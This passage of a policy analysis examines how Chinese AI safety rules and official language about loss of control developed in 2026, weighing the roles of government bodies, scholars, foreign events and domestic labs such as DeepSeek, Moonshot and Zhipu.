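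Some apparently voluntary safety work may also follow from government rules. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 gives an ethics committee the power to block the release of its more capable open models. In April of that year, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees that review projects before they proceed. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that exception. DeepSeek may already have had a committee, and the power to stop a release of weights may be its own addition.

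Moonshot's decision to weaken the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to interpret. The company announced it eight days after the commerce ministry proposed to restrict AI tools for finding security flaws. Moonshot gave its own safety reasons, and eight days is very little time to retrain and test a model. It may have acted independently, or it may have known about the proposal in advance.

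### Why did Xi start talking about loss of control?

Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 changed the terms Chinese officials use to discuss AI. "Controllability" was already a familiar word in Chinese policy, but it could mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi instead used *shikong* (失控), which means loss of control. According to Arcesati, this was the first time Xi was known to have mentioned that danger about AI in particular, though he had raised it with the Politburo in January when discussing future technologies in general.

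Arcesati is not sure that Xi shares the worries of AI safety researchers. The day before the speech, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published an essay with a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power. A society could lose its judgement by relying too much on chatbots, even if they stayed obedient.

In November *Qiushi* wrote about an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Zhipu and Alibaba had both announced projects in recursive self-improvement by then, so their work may have drawn the journal's attention to the subject. But TC260 had already warned about it in September, three days before Tang reported Zhipu's first results, and Zheng Nanning had done so in July 2025.

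Zheng's briefing of the Politburo in April 2025 is the best evidence that scholars influenced the change. Foreign scientists have had access too. Concordia AI reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who fears that AI could escape human control, discussed safety privately with Chinese officials during the 2025 conference.

Legal scholars have had less success with their own proposals. Three groups have published drafts of a comprehensive AI law:

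- Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have updated their "Model Law" several times. Their outline for version 4.0, from spring 2026, would make developers monitor and assess extreme risks, including catastrophes caused by loss of control.
- A group centred on the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft in 2024. In 2026 it argued that the law could not ignore extreme risks, and called for emergency procedures and accountability.
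- Scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026. It would ban some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and leave most of the detail to later regulations.

The government has not rushed to pass an AI law. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 included submitting a draft to the legislature, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislative work for AI's "healthy development". Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a unified law for now. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* found that much of the academic debate seemed to have little effect on policy. Xi's call for new laws may help the scholars, but in October 2026 AI Safety in China was still covering expert drafts.

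Foreign events explain the timing better than scholars' influence does, because scholars had been giving similar warnings for years. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing by showing how much AI could speed up cyberattacks. The Straits Times found that warnings from Anthropic's researchers also drew attention in China in September, but Xi had already spoken by then. The examples in TC260's latest framework show that officials were also following problems at foreign labs.

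Chinese officials have not simply adopted American views. The government can accept that a danger exists and still distrust an American company's solution. Officials rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in the same month that TC260 warned about AI improving itself beyond human control.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum as Arcesati, offers an explanation that gives Chinese labs a large role. Lu argues that when the labs' models were far behind, officials could treat model safety as a distant problem and regulate only how people used the models. Once the models approached the frontier, the danger became China's own problem. Lu adds that a country that wants to lead in AI also needs to show foreign audiences that it takes their concerns seriously.

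On this account, the labs changed the government's language through the models they built. This explanation fits the order of events better than the idea that officials copied the labs' commitments. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was already close to Mythos at finding software flaws when officials began discussing export controls. Foreign accidents gave officials vivid examples, and scholars had supplied many of the concepts, but strong Chinese models made it much harder to treat the problem as another country's.

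New language has not yet changed what regulators spend most of their time on. Graylin and colleagues found regulators still focused on content at the conference where Xi spoke, and expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support. The evidence from CAICT is mixed. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its main safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

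### Do the labs lead or follow?

One reason to think the labs have real influence is that rules often became easier for them. The 2023 rules, the chatbot standards and the rules on AI companions all lost demanding provisions from one version to the next, and the export controls turned out milder than the options discussed in July. Companies took part in drafting or consultation in several of these cases. In addition, Zhou Bowen leads the group that will write future AI safety standards, and his laboratory has spent years studying the dangers that officials now discuss.

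But almost all of those changes made compliance easier. None is evidence that a company persuaded the state to require more safety from its competitors. Zhou might yet do that, but he runs a government-supported laboratory and answers to different interests than Tang or Liang.

The evidence that labs follow the state is stronger when it comes to choosing which issues to address. TC260 raised loss of control before the AIIA did, and the AIIA, which organised the companies' commitments, is itself close to a ministry. Ministries also decided when to limit exports. Companies can even lose influence as they succeed, since Singer and Sheehan find that China's leaders have tended to tighten control when they feel technologically strong. The labs seem to have the most influence over how burdensome a rule is, once officials have decided to make it.

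DeepSeek's new policy could provide a better test of whether labs shape the rules. It sorts models by comparing them with the strongest open and closed rivals, an idea distinctive enough that outsiders would recognise it in a TC260 standard. People in the drafting group would then need to confirm that it came from DeepSeek. In early 2026, two scholars at Tongji University had already proposed three levels of control for open models, based on how capable a model is and how widely it could spread, so their proposal might also have influenced such a standard.
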